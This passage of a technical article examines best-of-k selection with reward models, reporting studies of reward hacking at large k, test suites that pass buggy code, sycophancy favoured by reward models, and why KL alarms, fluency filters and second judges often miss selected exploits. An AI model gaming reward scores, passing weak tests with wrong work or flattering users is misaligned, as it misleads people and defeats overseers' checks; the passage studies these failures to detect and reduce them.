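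*RewardBench 2* (2025) argues that best-of-k is better seen as a way to spend more computation on each answer than as a baseline for RLHF, but accepts that comparisons with PPO can still be valid. This view may help explain why researchers now tend to study the methods separately. The recent experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters, so they don't show how the two methods compare on much larger ones. A fair test would record the proxy score at several points in a PPO run, choose the k that matches each score, and have people compare the answers.

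## Best-of-k on tasks where quality can be checked independently

Maths problems have known answers, so researchers can use a reward model to select one of k solutions to each problem and count how many selections are correct, without relying on a gold reward model or a human judge, both of which can make mistakes. On such tests, selection with a good reward model still helps at k = 8,192, while selection with a poor one can do worse than taking the language model's first answer.

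### Thousands of samples, four reward models

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) used questions from three benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams, here college maths and chemistry) and MATH (advanced problems). They generated about 20,000 answers to each question, repeatedly drew 8,192 of them at random, and used four open reward models to select among them. The table shows the results for Phi-3-Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, as changes in accuracy relative to a single sample.

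| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| Armo-RM | 8 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 13.1% would take a model from 80% correct to about 90.5%. The GSM8K figures are precise to about one percentage point. The MMLU figures are much noisier, and the loss with OASST on that benchmark could be due to chance.

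Phi-3-Mini's results were typical of the four base models Huang and colleagues tested, across 11 pairings of a model with a benchmark. With OASST as the reward model, best-of-8,192 was less accurate than a single sample in 9 of the 11 pairings. With the other three reward models, it was more accurate in all 33 combinations, though a few of the gains were within the margin of error. The spread was widest for Mistral-7B on MATH, where selection cut accuracy by 20% with OASST and more than doubled it with Llama-RM. The base model, questions and k were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the reward model.

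A bigger reward model wasn't always better. With every base model, Armo-RM did best on GSM8K, but the smaller Llama-RM beat it on MATH.

A plot of the scores for a single GSM8K question suggests why selection can still work at such a large k. Armo-RM gave its highest scores on that question to correct answers, so drawing more samples eventually makes a correct pick more likely. A reward model can be inaccurate elsewhere in its ranking as long as the answers at the very top are correct.

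A gain at k = 8,192 doesn't rule out reward hacking, because accuracy might have been higher at a smaller k. With OASST on GSM8K, accuracy rose above the single-sample level at smaller k but had fallen below it by k = 8,192. For some other combinations of reward model and benchmark, accuracy kept rising as k grew.

### Falls from the peak

*From Curiosity to Caution* reports how far the accuracy of the selected answers falls after its peak. The paper sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, and selected among them with another OpenAssistant reward model. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, many of them outside mathematics.

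| Benchmark | Best accuracy at any k | Accuracy at k = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell in the same way with two small reward models from the newer Skywork series, which did worse than the older one. The table shows that adding samples past the peak lowered accuracy. It doesn't by itself show that best-of-512 was worse than no selection, because the peak in each row is the best of ten settings, including k = 1.

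### What the winning wrong answers looked like

The highest-scoring wrong answers look carefully reasoned. In one GSM8K question, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The difference between Raymond and David is therefore 100 pounds. Of 1,000 answers, the one that the reward model scored highest uses numbered steps and correctly gives David's amount as 100 pounds. It then halves David's amount instead of Sarah's to get Raymond's, and gives the difference as 50 pounds.

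In another question, Mandy borrows $100 at 2% interest a month and repays the loan after three months. She owes $106, but one high-scoring answer treated the rate as annual, miscalculated 100 × 0.02 × 0.25 as 5 instead of 0.5, and concluded that she owes $105. A high-scoring answer to a question about birdwatching took a two-day total of 50 birds to mean 50 on each day. But a short, correct solution to a question about a pet shop ranked 976th out of 1,000.

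These answers resemble the confident paragraphs about fridge air in the bread example. The reward model seems to have learned to give high scores to explanations with definitions, equations and numbered steps, which are usually good. But among hundreds of candidates, some have all of these features and a wrong result.

Formatting complicates the accuracy figures. The prompt told the model to finish with its answer after four hash marks. The wrong answers described above all left that out, while the correct ones that scored poorly included it. *From Curiosity to Caution* notes that some correct answers to easier problems also ignore the format. If the grader marks those as wrong, part of the measured fall reflects a preference for badly formatted answers rather than bad reasoning. The researchers also capped answers at 500 tokens on GSM8K and 1,024 on the other two benchmarks, so a reward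 model that favours long answers may have picked some that were cut off before reaching a result.

Such problems probably explain much of the BIG-Bench Hard result. Many of its questions offer a fixed list of options, so random guessing should get well over 1.7% of them right. An accuracy that low suggests that the grader often couldn't parse an answer. Ignoring the instructions is still a failure, and selection made it more common, but the drop from 17.3% to 1.7% isn't good evidence that the selected reasoning got ten times worse.

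### Checks that accept wrong solutions

Developers also select with scores that don't measure human preference. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict whether a solution is correct, then used this verifier to choose among sampled solutions. Accuracy rose until about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall, which they attributed to incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.

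For code, the usual check is a set of tests. A program that passes might still be wrong, because tests cover only some inputs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied systems that keep generating programs until one passes. Let c be the chance that a single attempt is correct and f the chance that it is wrong but passes anyway. If the tests never reject a correct program, then within k attempts

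$$P(\text{correct program returned}) = \frac{c}{c+f}\,\Big(1-(1-c-f)^k\Big)$$

More attempts move the bracketed term towards 1 but leave c/(c+f) unchanged. Best-of-k with a pass/fail score and random tie-breaking follows the same formula. If a quarter of a model's passing programs for some task are wrong, a quarter of the programs it returns for that task will be wrong at any k.

Across many tasks, however, the share of wrong programs grows with k, because a few attempts finish the easy tasks and further sampling mostly adds solutions to hard ones. For example, a made-up benchmark might have half easy tasks (c = 80%, f = 1%) and half hard tasks (c = 1%, f = 4%).

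| k | Tasks with a correct program | Tasks with a wrong program that passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 2.5% | 38.0 points |
| 3 | 50.5% | 6.3% | 44.2 points |
| 100 | 59.3% | 40.4% | 18.9 points |

Accuracy never falls as k increases, so k = 100 is best if only correct programs count. But if shipping a bug does as much harm as a correct program does good, k = 3 is best, and k = 100 is half as useful as a single attempt.

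Stroebl and colleagues found the same trade-off with real models. They sampled 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, and accepted the first to pass the benchmark's ordinary tests. They then checked that program with a much larger set of hidden tests. A correct program scored 1, no program scored 0 and a faulty program incurred a penalty. When the penalty was four times the reward for a correct program, the best k was 5 or less for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison, even when the computation used was ignored. At higher penalties the best k could be zero, meaning that the model shouldn't attempt the task. For some model families the share of faulty programs rose slowly, and the best k was much larger when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

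Weaker models wrote more of these faulty programs, which limits how far sampling can make up for a weak model. If GPT-4o's first attempts are correct more often than a weaker model's passing programs are, the weaker model can't catch up at any k. This was true of several of the models tested.

The faulty programs mostly contained ordinary mistakes. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to whole numbers, and the tests didn't expose this because they contained only whole numbers. Others failed on an empty list or were too slow for large inputs. The faulty programs were also less readable than correct ones. For instance, they were worse at following the naming style the prompt asked for. A few counted as failures partly because the task description was ambiguous.

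Newer models solve nearly all of HumanEval on the first attempt, so the values of k are out of date. The formula still applies to harder tasks with incomplete tests. Stroebl and colleagues add that people rarely have human-written tests for new code. Tests written by a model may accept more wrong programs and reject correct ones.

### Flattery

Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user when it shouldn't, has no simple answer key. Researchers can still test for it by putting a false claim in the prompt and checking whether the model agrees with it.

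In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used the reward model from Claude 2's training to choose among up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. They measured three kinds of sycophancy: kinder feedback on an argument when the user says they like it, factual answers that shift towards the user's guess, and repetition of the user's mistakes. The last two became less common as k grew. They also found that biased feedback and repetition of mistakes became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

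Selection and reinforcement learning had opposite effects on repeated mistakes, even with the same reward model. This is some of the most direct evidence that selection can be safer, but the comparison is imperfect. The two methods started from different models, reinforcement learning used its own mix of prompts, and k went no higher than 32. Sharma and colleagues don't settle what caused the difference.

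The reward model tended to favor sycophantic answers. When the researchers added an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers, selection with the same reward model consistently yielded less sycophantic ones. They also tested much stronger selection, with 4,096 answers from a model instructed to agree convincingly with 266 common misconceptions. Selection reduced sycophancy on average. On the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge could have found a truthful answer about 75% of the time, but selection with the Claude 2 reward model yielded one only about 25% of the time.

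Averages over prompts can also hide harm. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used questions where the user suggests a wrong answer and had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-k makes agreement more common whenever agreeing answers are overrepresented near the top of the ranking, so it could worsen sycophancy on many of those prompts while improving the overall average. A higher average score doesn't determine what happens at large k, though, because a few corrections could still score highest.

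Reward models differ a lot in how often a user's suggestion leads them to prefer a wrong answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took cases where a reward model had preferred the correct answer and measured how often it switched to a wrong answer the user suggested. On multiple-choice versions of GSM8K questions, a 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork reward model switched 59.6% of the time, and a related 8-billion-parameter model switched 25.2% of the time. In each case where a model switched, best-of-2 would return the wrong answer if the sample contained just those two answers.

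Some of the variation may come from the training data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more validating of two answers than the less validating one. Over all claims, the gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture varied values. Much of this preference was appropriate, because the user was right. But for invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Reward models trained on these two datasets could therefore push selection in opposite directions when a user is wrong about a quarrel with a friend.

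### Length and formatting

Selection also favours longer and more heavily formatted answers. In the AlpacaFarm experiment described earlier, best-of-16 answers were about twice as long as unselected ones. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that, with Llama-3-8B as the base model and four different reward models, the share of selected answers that used bold text or lists rose with k. For a reward model deliberately trained to favour both, the share with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

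Those shifts are modest, considering that the researchers planted the bias on purpose. Bold text does little harm in itself, but an answer chosen for its formatting may displace a better one.

Correcting the score for one such preference may strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. The model's answers got shorter, but it became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the base model's level. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, and the effect may be smaller under best-of-k selection, but the same logic applies because an answer that can't be chosen for its length must be chosen for something else. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any such correction on answers chosen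 by best-of-k or produced by a trained model, and checking confidence and sycophancy as well as length.

### Where the falls begin, and the k that developers use

The k at which selection starts to do harm varies widely. It was 5 or less for code when bugs had serious consequences, and about 400 for Cobbe and colleagues' verifier. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, performance began to fall somewhere below k = 512. With the best reward models in Huang and colleagues' tests, selecting from 8,192 samples still gave much better results than taking a single sample.

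Developers typically use far fewer samples than the largest of these experiments. Lambert reports 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt for fine-tuning on selected answers, and WebGPT used at most 64. The losses at k = 8,192 are therefore a poor guide to everyday use. But 10 to 30 is above the limit for serious bugs, and several ordinary reward models in *APLOT* stopped helping within that range, at a k of about 19. A few hundred questions with known answers would usually be enough to detect a drop as large as the one on GSM8K, at least for questions of the same kind.

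## Why errors found by selection are easy to miss

When PPO exploits a reward model, the language model often drifts far from where it started, its answers get longer, or its text becomes repetitive. These signs are weaker with best-of-k selection, so a developer who relies on the usual monitoring can easily miss selected answers that exploit the reward model. But selection also produces rejected candidates for every prompt, and a developer who saves and grades them can measure reward hacking directly.

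### Warning signals under PPO and selection

| Signal | PPO | Best-of-k selection |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | Can show a collapse, but often look healthy during reward hacking | None |
| Proxy score | Usually rises | Rises with k, even if the scores are random |
| KL divergence | Depends on the run, and can reach 100 nats or more | At most log k − (k−1)/k, whatever the reward model |
| Strange or repetitive text | Can become the model's usual style | At most k times as common as in the base model |
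| Length and formatting | Can shift a lot | Usually shift less |
| Rejected alternatives | None for the final model's answers | k − 1 per prompt, if the developer saves them |
| Repair | Retrain the language model | Replace the reward model |

Selection produces no training curve, but this is a limited loss because reward can rise during training even as the model gets worse. *R-Align* (2026) used two language models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, as judges to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Reward rose steadily under both. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. Only these periodic tests revealed the difference. Developers can run the same tests on selected answers as they increase k, just as they would during training.

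The proxy score is even less informative under selection than under PPO, because the winner's average score can't fall as k grows. Comparing scores between reward models doesn't help either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used three reward models to select among up to 405 answers from a small Gemma model. The winners chosen by the ordinary Bradley-Terry model had the highest proxy scores but the lowest scores from the gold model.

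Beirami and colleagues proved a limit on the KL divergence that best-of-k selection can produce, and it is the same for an excellent reward model as for a useless one. Nakano and colleagues stopped PPO on their largest WebGPT model at about 12 nats. An alarm set at 5 nats would have gone off during that run, but selection can't trigger it until k reaches about 400.

Fluency checks can also miss these errors. Suppose a filter flags the strangest 0.1% of the base model's answers. Best-of-16 makes any kind of answer at most 16 times as common, so it can trigger the filter at most 1.6% of the time. PPO could trigger it on nearly every answer if the model settled into a strange style. The limit that protects users from rare exploits therefore also makes any filter for unusual text less effective. Over 10,000 queries, the count could still rise from about 10 flags to 160, so it makes sense to compare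 totals at k = 1 and at the chosen k. But a fluent answer that cites an invented study might not trigger the filter.

Length is easier to monitor, because a developer using selection can plot it against k. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Selection will usually change length less than PPO does, and the plot won't reveal a reward model that prefers wrong answers of ordinary length.

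### What the rejected candidates show

Best-of-4 returned answer C to the bread question and rejected B, the correct explanation. A reviewer who compared the two would notice that they gave different causes. Wahi lists the candidate pool and the selection decisions as things people can inspect directly, whereas a trained model's weights are hard to interpret.

Errors are also easier to fix with best-of-k selection. A developer who corrects the reward model can use it on the next query without retraining the language model. If the old candidates were saved, the developer can rescore them to see which past answers would change. A PPO-trained model keeps what it learned from the faulty scores until someone retrains it or goes back to an earlier version.

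These advantages depend on keeping the rejected candidates. If a chat product generates 16 answers and deletes the 15 that aren't selected, its developers have little more to inspect than they would with a PPO-trained model.

Reading candidates at random is a slow way to find rare exploits. If an exploit appears in 1 in 1,000 answers and always gets the top score, 100 pools of 16 answers contain 1.6 exploits on average. The 100 winners include almost as many, and reading only the winners takes a sixteenth of the work. With pools of 1,000, about 63 of the 100 winners would be exploits. Selecting from much larger pools than the product uses is therefore a good way to find the reward model's errors, although this example requires generating 100,000 answers.

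### Why accuracy on ordinary pairs says little about the winner

Developers usually test a reward model by how often it picks the better of two answers. An exploit that makes up 1 in 1,000 answers appears in only 0.2% of random pairs, so it can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. On a test of 2,000 pairs with accuracy around 75%, the standard error is about one point, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take nearly 190,000 pairs. Yet best-of-k selection would return the same exploit most of the time at k = 1,000.

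The table compares three imaginary reward models. An answer's quality is the share of the base model's answers that it beats, so the average without selection is 0.5. With a perfect reward model, the average would be 0.94 at k = 16 and 0.999 at k = 1,000.

| Reward model | Accuracy on random pairs | Quality at k = 16 | Quality at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the worst 0.1% of answers at the top, ranks the rest correctly | 99.8% | 0.93 | 0.37 |
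| Reverses the order of the best 10%, ranks the rest correctly | 99.0% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Ranks the best 10% correctly, puts the rest below them in random order | 59.5% | 0.87 | 1.00 |

At k = 1,000, ranking the three reward models by accuracy gives exactly the reverse of the correct order. The third model is barely better than guessing on random pairs, but it correctly ranks the best 10% of answers, and a pool that large almost always contains some of them.

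*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In their model, errors among the best answers do the most damage, and a reward model that ranks only the top 10% correctly can still come close to the best possible result. They also prove that errors don't affect the KL divergence if they leave the overall distribution of scores unchanged, so measuring the divergence wouldn't reveal these errors even under this kind of training.

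Regret is the quality lost by optimising a flawed score instead of the true one. As Fluri and colleagues put it in the title of a 2024 paper, "low training error does not guarantee low regret". The first reward model in the table, for example, has an error rate of 0.2% but a regret of about 0.63 at k = 1,000.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts regret in practice. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the result of optimising it was 0.75 for best-of-k and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy was therefore more useful for predicting the results of selection, but proxies with similar accuracy could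 still behave very differently. With one gold model, the gold score barely fell as k grew, while with another it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy.

One result from Wen and colleagues seems to contradict the emphasis on top-scoring answers. The most predictive test pairs for best-of-k matched a middling answer with a poor one, while those for PPO matched a very good answer with a middling one. They suggest that this is because best-of-k optimises less strongly. This fits the table, where the reward models' errors matter much less at k = 16 than at k = 1,000. A test built from middling answers may be right for a small k and miss the errors that matter at a large one.

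They also found that, for the same total number of answers, testing more answers per prompt was usually better than testing more prompts with only two answers each.

### What RewardBench 2 predicts

*RewardBench 2* asks a reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four on most of its 1,865 prompts. To test whether the scores predict practical results, the paper used 113 reward models to select among 16 answers on seven other benchmarks, in areas including mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its best-of-16 performance was 0.87.

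PPO results were harder to predict. The researchers trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar performance. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they were built on a different model from the one being trained. Using different training prompts for the reward model and PPO also hurt the results. The researchers concluded that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF.

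The correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-16 performance is an advantage for selection, because a developer choosing a reward model can learn a lot from a test that takes fairly little compute. However, the correlation doesn't show how large k can safely be, because it was measured only at k = 16, where a rare exploit would decide few of the selections. Two reward models could have the same benchmark score and the same best-of-16 performance but perform differently at k = 1,000.

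Benchmarks also predict performance less well when quality depends on a particular person's preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three personalised benchmarks' rankings of reward models with the models' performance in use. For best-of-k, the rank correlations were 0.09 for the two existing benchmarks and 0.26 for the new one. For PPO, they ranged from 0.03 to 0.37. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, so they are probably imprecise.

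### Why a second judge may share the fault

Having a second model grade the selected answers helps only if it doesn't overrate the same answers as the first. Suppose each model overrates 1% of answers. If their errors are unrelated, the second model catches 99% of the answers the first overrates, but if it also overrates 60% of those answers, it catches only 40%. Models with overlapping errors would also agree more often on ordinary answers, which could make the check look better than it is.

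In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this under best-of-k. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, producing 25 reward models per task. The models' accuracy on ordinary preference pairs differed by only about a percentage point. But two models with different pretraining seeds chose different best-of-16 answers more than half the time, on both summarisation and helpfulness.

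The selected responses scored highest on the reward model that selected them, lower on models with the same pretraining, and much lower on models with different pretraining. The gap persisted in larger models. A judge that shares the selecting model's pretraining is therefore likely to overrate the selected responses.

Shared preference data can cause the same problem. When Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated models trained by reinforcement learning, a large judge model fine-tuned on the same comparisons as the reward models detected less reward hacking than PaLM 2, a Google model that wasn't trained on those comparisons. Some errors also appeared across reward models with different pretraining. In one example, all the reward models gave a positive score to a long reply that didn't answer the question.

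A reward model's base model affects how it scores even one-word answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. Two of them, from the same developer and trained on the same preference data, scored answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The experiment shows that training on identical preference data doesn't erase what a reward model inherits from its base model, although a preference for freedom isn't a factual error.

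Choosing a judge from another company helps less than it would if models made errors independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after accounting for shared developers.

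Nor does a large panel solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. If m judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\varphi}$$

independent votes. With φ at 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.18 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Many of the items divided human annotators too, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on pairs from the original RewardBench, which are closer to what a reward model judges.

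Even a different kind of judge may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models from two vendors. Its results don't show whether shared training, literal reading of the rubric or something else was responsible.

### Auditing selection with one pool of answers

A direct test measures quality at many values of k. It has four steps:

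1. Sample a large pool of N answers to each test prompt from the base model.
2. Score the answers with the reward model and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Grade their quality by a method that doesn't depend on the reward model, such as an answer key, hidden tests or expert readers who can't see the scores.
4. Estimate the average score and average quality at each k, then plot both.

For the last step, a developer could run best-of-k many times with fresh answers, but Nakano and colleagues describe a much cheaper estimator. It considers every possible set of k answers from the pool and averages the quality of the winners. There is no need to list the sets. The answer ranked i-th from the bottom wins whenever the other k − 1 answers all come from the i − 1 below it. If q_i is the quality of that answer, the estimate is

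$$\hat{Q}(k) = \sum_{i=k}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}\, q_i$$

The estimator is unbiased because each set of k independent samples is a fair trial of best-of-k. It also uses the same pool for every k up to N.

Take the four answers to the bread question and add a fifth, E, which suggests toasting stale slices. Suppose E has a proxy score of 0.1 and a quality of −0.1. In order of score, the pool is D, E, A, B, C, with qualities of −0.7, −0.1, 0.6, 1.2 and −0.5. There are ten ways to choose three answers. C wins in six of them, B in three and A in one, so the estimated quality at k = 3 is

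$$\frac{6(-0.5)+3(1.2)+1(0.6)}{10} = 0.12$$

The same calculation for each k gives:

| k | Average proxy score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1.50 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 1.60 | −0.50 |

The score rises as k grows, but quality peaks at k = 2 and then falls. The estimate at k = 5 depends entirely on one answer, so a real pool should be several times larger than the largest k being tested. A real audit also averages over many prompts, preferably with separate curves for easy and hard ones.

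Grading is usually the most expensive step, but not every answer needs it. In a pool of 1,000, the 100 highest-scoring answers account for about 99.9% of the weight at k = 64. At k = 16 they account for about 82%, so the graders also need a sample of the lower-scoring answers.

Nakano and colleagues graded with a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons. Its estimates predicted human preferences well up to k = 64, but the researchers expected them to be too optimistic at much larger k, because selection would eventually exploit the second model's errors too. If a model must do the grading, Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating it against known answers for each combination of judge and model.

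An audit also misses exploits that never appear in its pools. A pool of 1,000 answers has about a 10% chance of containing a 1-in-10,000 exploit. If the exploit is possible on every prompt, though, about 48 out of 500 such pools would contain it.

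## Selection rules that guard against reward-model errors

If an audit shows that quality falls at large k, a developer can lower k, improve the reward model, or use a selection rule that doesn't always return the highest-scoring response. Some of these rules keep quality from collapsing as the number of samples grows. But they replace k with another setting that can also be set too aggressively, and each relies on an assumption about where the reward model's errors lie.

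### How accurate the reward model has to be

Huang and colleagues proved a limit on how far best-of-k can fall short of a better policy, such as one that gives only good answers. The limit depends on two quantities. The first is coverage, which measures how rare the better policy's answers are under the base model:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

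If 5% of the base model's answers are good, and the better policy gives only those, C is 20. The other quantity is ε², the average squared gap between proxy score and true quality on the base model's own answers, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the shortfall in average quality is at most about

$$\frac{C}{k} + \sqrt{k\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The coverage term, C/k, falls as k grows because a larger set of candidates is more likely to contain a good answer. When 5% of answers are good, 60 samples include at least one about 95% of the time.

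The error term, √(kε²), comes from the limit on the density ratio. That limit keeps the average squared error on the selected answers to at most kε², so the average error is at most √(kε²).

The table uses C = 20 and ε = 0.01, which means that scores are typically wrong by one hundredth of the scale.

| k | Coverage term | Error term | Limit on the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
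| 252 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even at the best k, 252, the guarantee allows a shortfall of about a quarter of the scale. Lowering that bound to 0.1 would require ε of about 0.003. This is demanding, because a worthless answer with a perfect score would then use up the whole error allowance if it made up just 1 in 135,000 of the base model's answers.

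Real reward models often do much better than this limit, because the limit is set by the worst arrangement of errors for each k. At k = 100, the worst case is roughly that 1% of answers are overrated by 0.1. The same ε could come from 1 answer in 10,000 being overrated by a full point, and best-of-100 would return one of those only 1% of the time. This helps explain how selection can still improve accuracy at k = 8,192 with reward models that are far too inaccurate for the theorem to be useful.

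Each prompt also has its own C and ε, so the best k differs between prompts. A developer who knows neither quantity can't calculate the best k.

### Separating search from trust

In best-of-k, k determines both how widely the procedure searches and how heavily it relies on the reward model. A small k misses rare good answers, but increasing k gives more weight to rare reward-model errors. Huang and colleagues proved that this tradeoff limits best-of-k even at the best k. In some cases, its shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's error, while the best possible method's shrinks in proportion to ε. Making the reward model 1,000 times as accurate would then improve the guarantee for best-of-k by a factor of only 100.

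Their alternative, Inference-Time Pessimism, uses separate settings for the two jobs. The number of samples controls the search, and a penalty β controls how far the outputs can move towards high scores. The algorithm aims for the distribution with the highest average score after subtracting β times the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

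Because this divergence squares the change in each answer's probability, it makes large increases for a few rare answers very costly. The solution multiplies each answer's base probability by the weight

$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where the cutoff λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Answers that score below λ never appear. Above it, the weight rises in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it would rise exponentially.

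The algorithm approximates this distribution in three steps:

1. Sample a set of answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ that makes the average weight in the set equal to one.
3. Go through the answers one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted. If none is accepted, return one more ordinary sample.

Statisticians call this accept-or-reject procedure rejection sampling. It takes roughly 1/β samples, or 20 for β = 0.05. Doing the same with a KL penalty could take e^(1/β) samples, or about 485 million for the same β.

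In the earlier example, a well-chosen β gives a limit of about 0.13, compared with 0.24 for best-of-k. Reaching that limit takes about 450 samples rather than 252, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With β fixed, the guarantee holds however many more samples the developer adds. Quality that starts above the guaranteed level can still drop, but not below that level.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, Inference-Time Pessimism had a smaller advantage over best-of-k than the theory might suggest. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model, the difference was clearest with the weakest reward model, OASST. On GSM8K, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while Inference-Time Pessimism raised it by 0.9%. Inference-Time Pessimism did better in 8 of the 12 combinations of benchmark and reward model, but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

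The comparison also favoured the new rule, because Huang and colleagues used the best β but did not tune k. *From Curiosity to Caution* notes that Inference-Time Pessimism struggled to beat best-of-k with a well-chosen k, and calls it too conservative in practice. Huang and colleagues offer another explanation. Every task they tested had answers that were either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-k is close to optimal on such tasks.

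### When taking the maximum is already optimal

Sriraman and Block argue that squared error and average quality are often the wrong measures. Reward models learn from comparisons, and squared error depends on the scale of the scores, which does not affect which answer best-of-k selects. Sriraman and Block instead use pairwise error, the share of random pairs of base-model answers that the reward model puts in the wrong order, and judge the result by its win rate against the base model.

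Without constants and logarithms, best-of-k's win rate falls short of a better policy's by at most about

$$k\,\varepsilon_{\text{pair}} + \mathcal{E}_k$$

Here ε_pair is the pairwise error, and the second term measures how much of the better policy's probability lies above k times the base model's. If the better policy gives only the good 5% of answers, each is at most 20 times as likely as under the base model, so this term is zero when k is at least 20.

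Well-tuned best-of-k is provably optimal in this setting, meaning that no other rule based on sampling and scoring can guarantee a substantially better win rate. But the error term grows with k. A reward model that orders 95% of pairs correctly has a pairwise error of 0.05, and at k = 20 the limit reaches 1, which guarantees nothing. The theorem helps explain why well-tuned best-of-k is hard to beat, but it doesn't show that any particular reward model is safe to use.

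An example shows how this result and Huang and colleagues' can both hold. Suppose 1% of a base model's answers are complete proofs worth 1, and the rest are flawed attempts worth at most 0.1. A reward model ranks every answer correctly except that it puts the next-best 1% above the proofs. It misorders only 0.02% of random pairs, but at a large k, selection returns a flawed attempt nearly every time. Its win rate is about 99%, compared with 99.5% for a perfect scorer, but its average quality is at most 0.1 instead of 1.

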